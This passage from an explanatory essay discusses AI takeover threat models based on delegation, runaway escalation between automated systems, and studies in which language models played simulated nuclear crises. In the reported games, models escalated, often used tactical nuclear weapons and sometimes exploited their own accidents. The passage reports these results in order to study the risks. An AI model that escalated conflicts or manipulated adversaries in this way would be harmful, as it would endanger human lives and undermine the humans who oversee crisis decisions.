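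In the model, the timing of a warning also matters. Suppose a serious failure in year 3 persuades people to stop delegating more functions, when machines already run 40% of them. That delays the danger by only 0.8 years, from year 4 to year 4.8. Stopping in year 1, at 20%, would delay it by 2.4 years. Going back to 10% in year 3 would delay it by 3.2 years, though by then the skills people need may be hard to recover.

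The model leaves out the AI's aims, so it shows when a takeover is possible but not whether one would happen. Ability and delegation are also independent in the model, although people would probably delegate faster to more capable machines.

### A disaster with no takeover

Machines could also cause a sudden disaster without seeking or gaining control. This could happen if two automated systems responded to each other with increasing strength, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash.

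A harmless case from 2011 shows how little intelligence this takes. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, perhaps because the seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it. Both programs followed their owners' instructions, so each round of adjustments multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened.

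Two armed forces could get into the same kind of loop. If one answers each attack with 1.2 times the force and the other with 0.9 times, each round multiplies the violence by 1.08, and it doubles in nine rounds. If the first side answers with 1.1 times the force instead, the multiplier is 0.99 and the fighting slowly dies down. Commanders would have nine days to notice the escalation before the violence doubled if each round took a day, but only nine seconds if each round took a second.

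Accidents become more likely as the number of automated responses grows. If each has a 2% chance of being more forceful than anyone intended, a crisis with 100 responses has an 87% chance of at least one such accident. The other side would see only the attack and might reasonably assume it was deliberate.

This kind of disaster doesn't require AI with superhuman ability or hostile aims, so it could happen earlier than a takeover. Its likelihood depends much more on how armed forces connect their systems and what they allow those systems to do than on the AI's abilities or aims. It could also lead to a takeover later, if a war left people desperate enough to hand more authority to machines or too weak to take it back.

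### War games with language models

Researchers have used simulated crises to test whether language models would make escalation more likely. In an experiment published in 2024, five models played games among eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated this design with two simple changes that users could make without retraining a model. These changes reduced escalation substantially, which suggests that some of the aggression came from how people had set up the models.

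Payne let models play longer and reason more. In his 21 games between rival nuclear powers, both sides moved at the same time, and each could announce one action and carry out another. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. This table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear threats or displays | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
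|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The high figures for tactical weapons are the most worrying, because they reflect choices that the models often made. The last column, on all-out war, needs more careful reading because it includes accidents. Payne had built in a small chance that a move would be more violent than the player intended, and only that player would know it was an accident. This rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

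Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Players sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the enemy would now think them reckless. Threats seldom worked, and opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25% of nuclear moves. If governments relied on such models in a real crisis, a threat meant to end the fighting could easily make it worse.

The games may exaggerate the danger, however. One side was told that its leader was willing to take risks, and in some scenarios the models were warned that backing down would lead to further losses. Every game had a winner, which rewards aggression more than real nuclear crises do. People didn't play the same games, so the results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. But Payne cites an earlier study of a crisis between the United States and China in which models were significantly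 more aggressive than national security experts.

Jensen and colleagues tested many more single decisions, collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible.

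Most of the nuclear options the models chose were threats. GLM, which chose nuclear options most often, recommended a nuclear threat in 22% of its answers on escalation and actual use in only about 1%. Gemini recommended no escalation most often (58%), but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often (1.9%). A government that tested Gemini on a few dozen questions could see no recommendation to use nuclear weapons and conclude that it was the most cautious adviser available.

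Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't distinguish bias from a reasonable judgment about a state with weaker conventional forces. Adding sentences about survival and nuclear strikes made three of the models more likely to choose nuclear options, so an official who described a crisis in alarming terms might get more alarming advice.

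Multiple-choice answers are limited evidence of what a model would do as part of a military staff. A real adviser could ask for more information, suggest a private message to the enemy or propose waiting a day. Officers might also reject its advice, though research on automation bias shows they can't be relied on to do so when they have only seconds to decide. None of these experiments tested the arrangement armed forces are most likely to use, in which several models summarise the intelligence, then draft and rank the options for a tired human to choose from.
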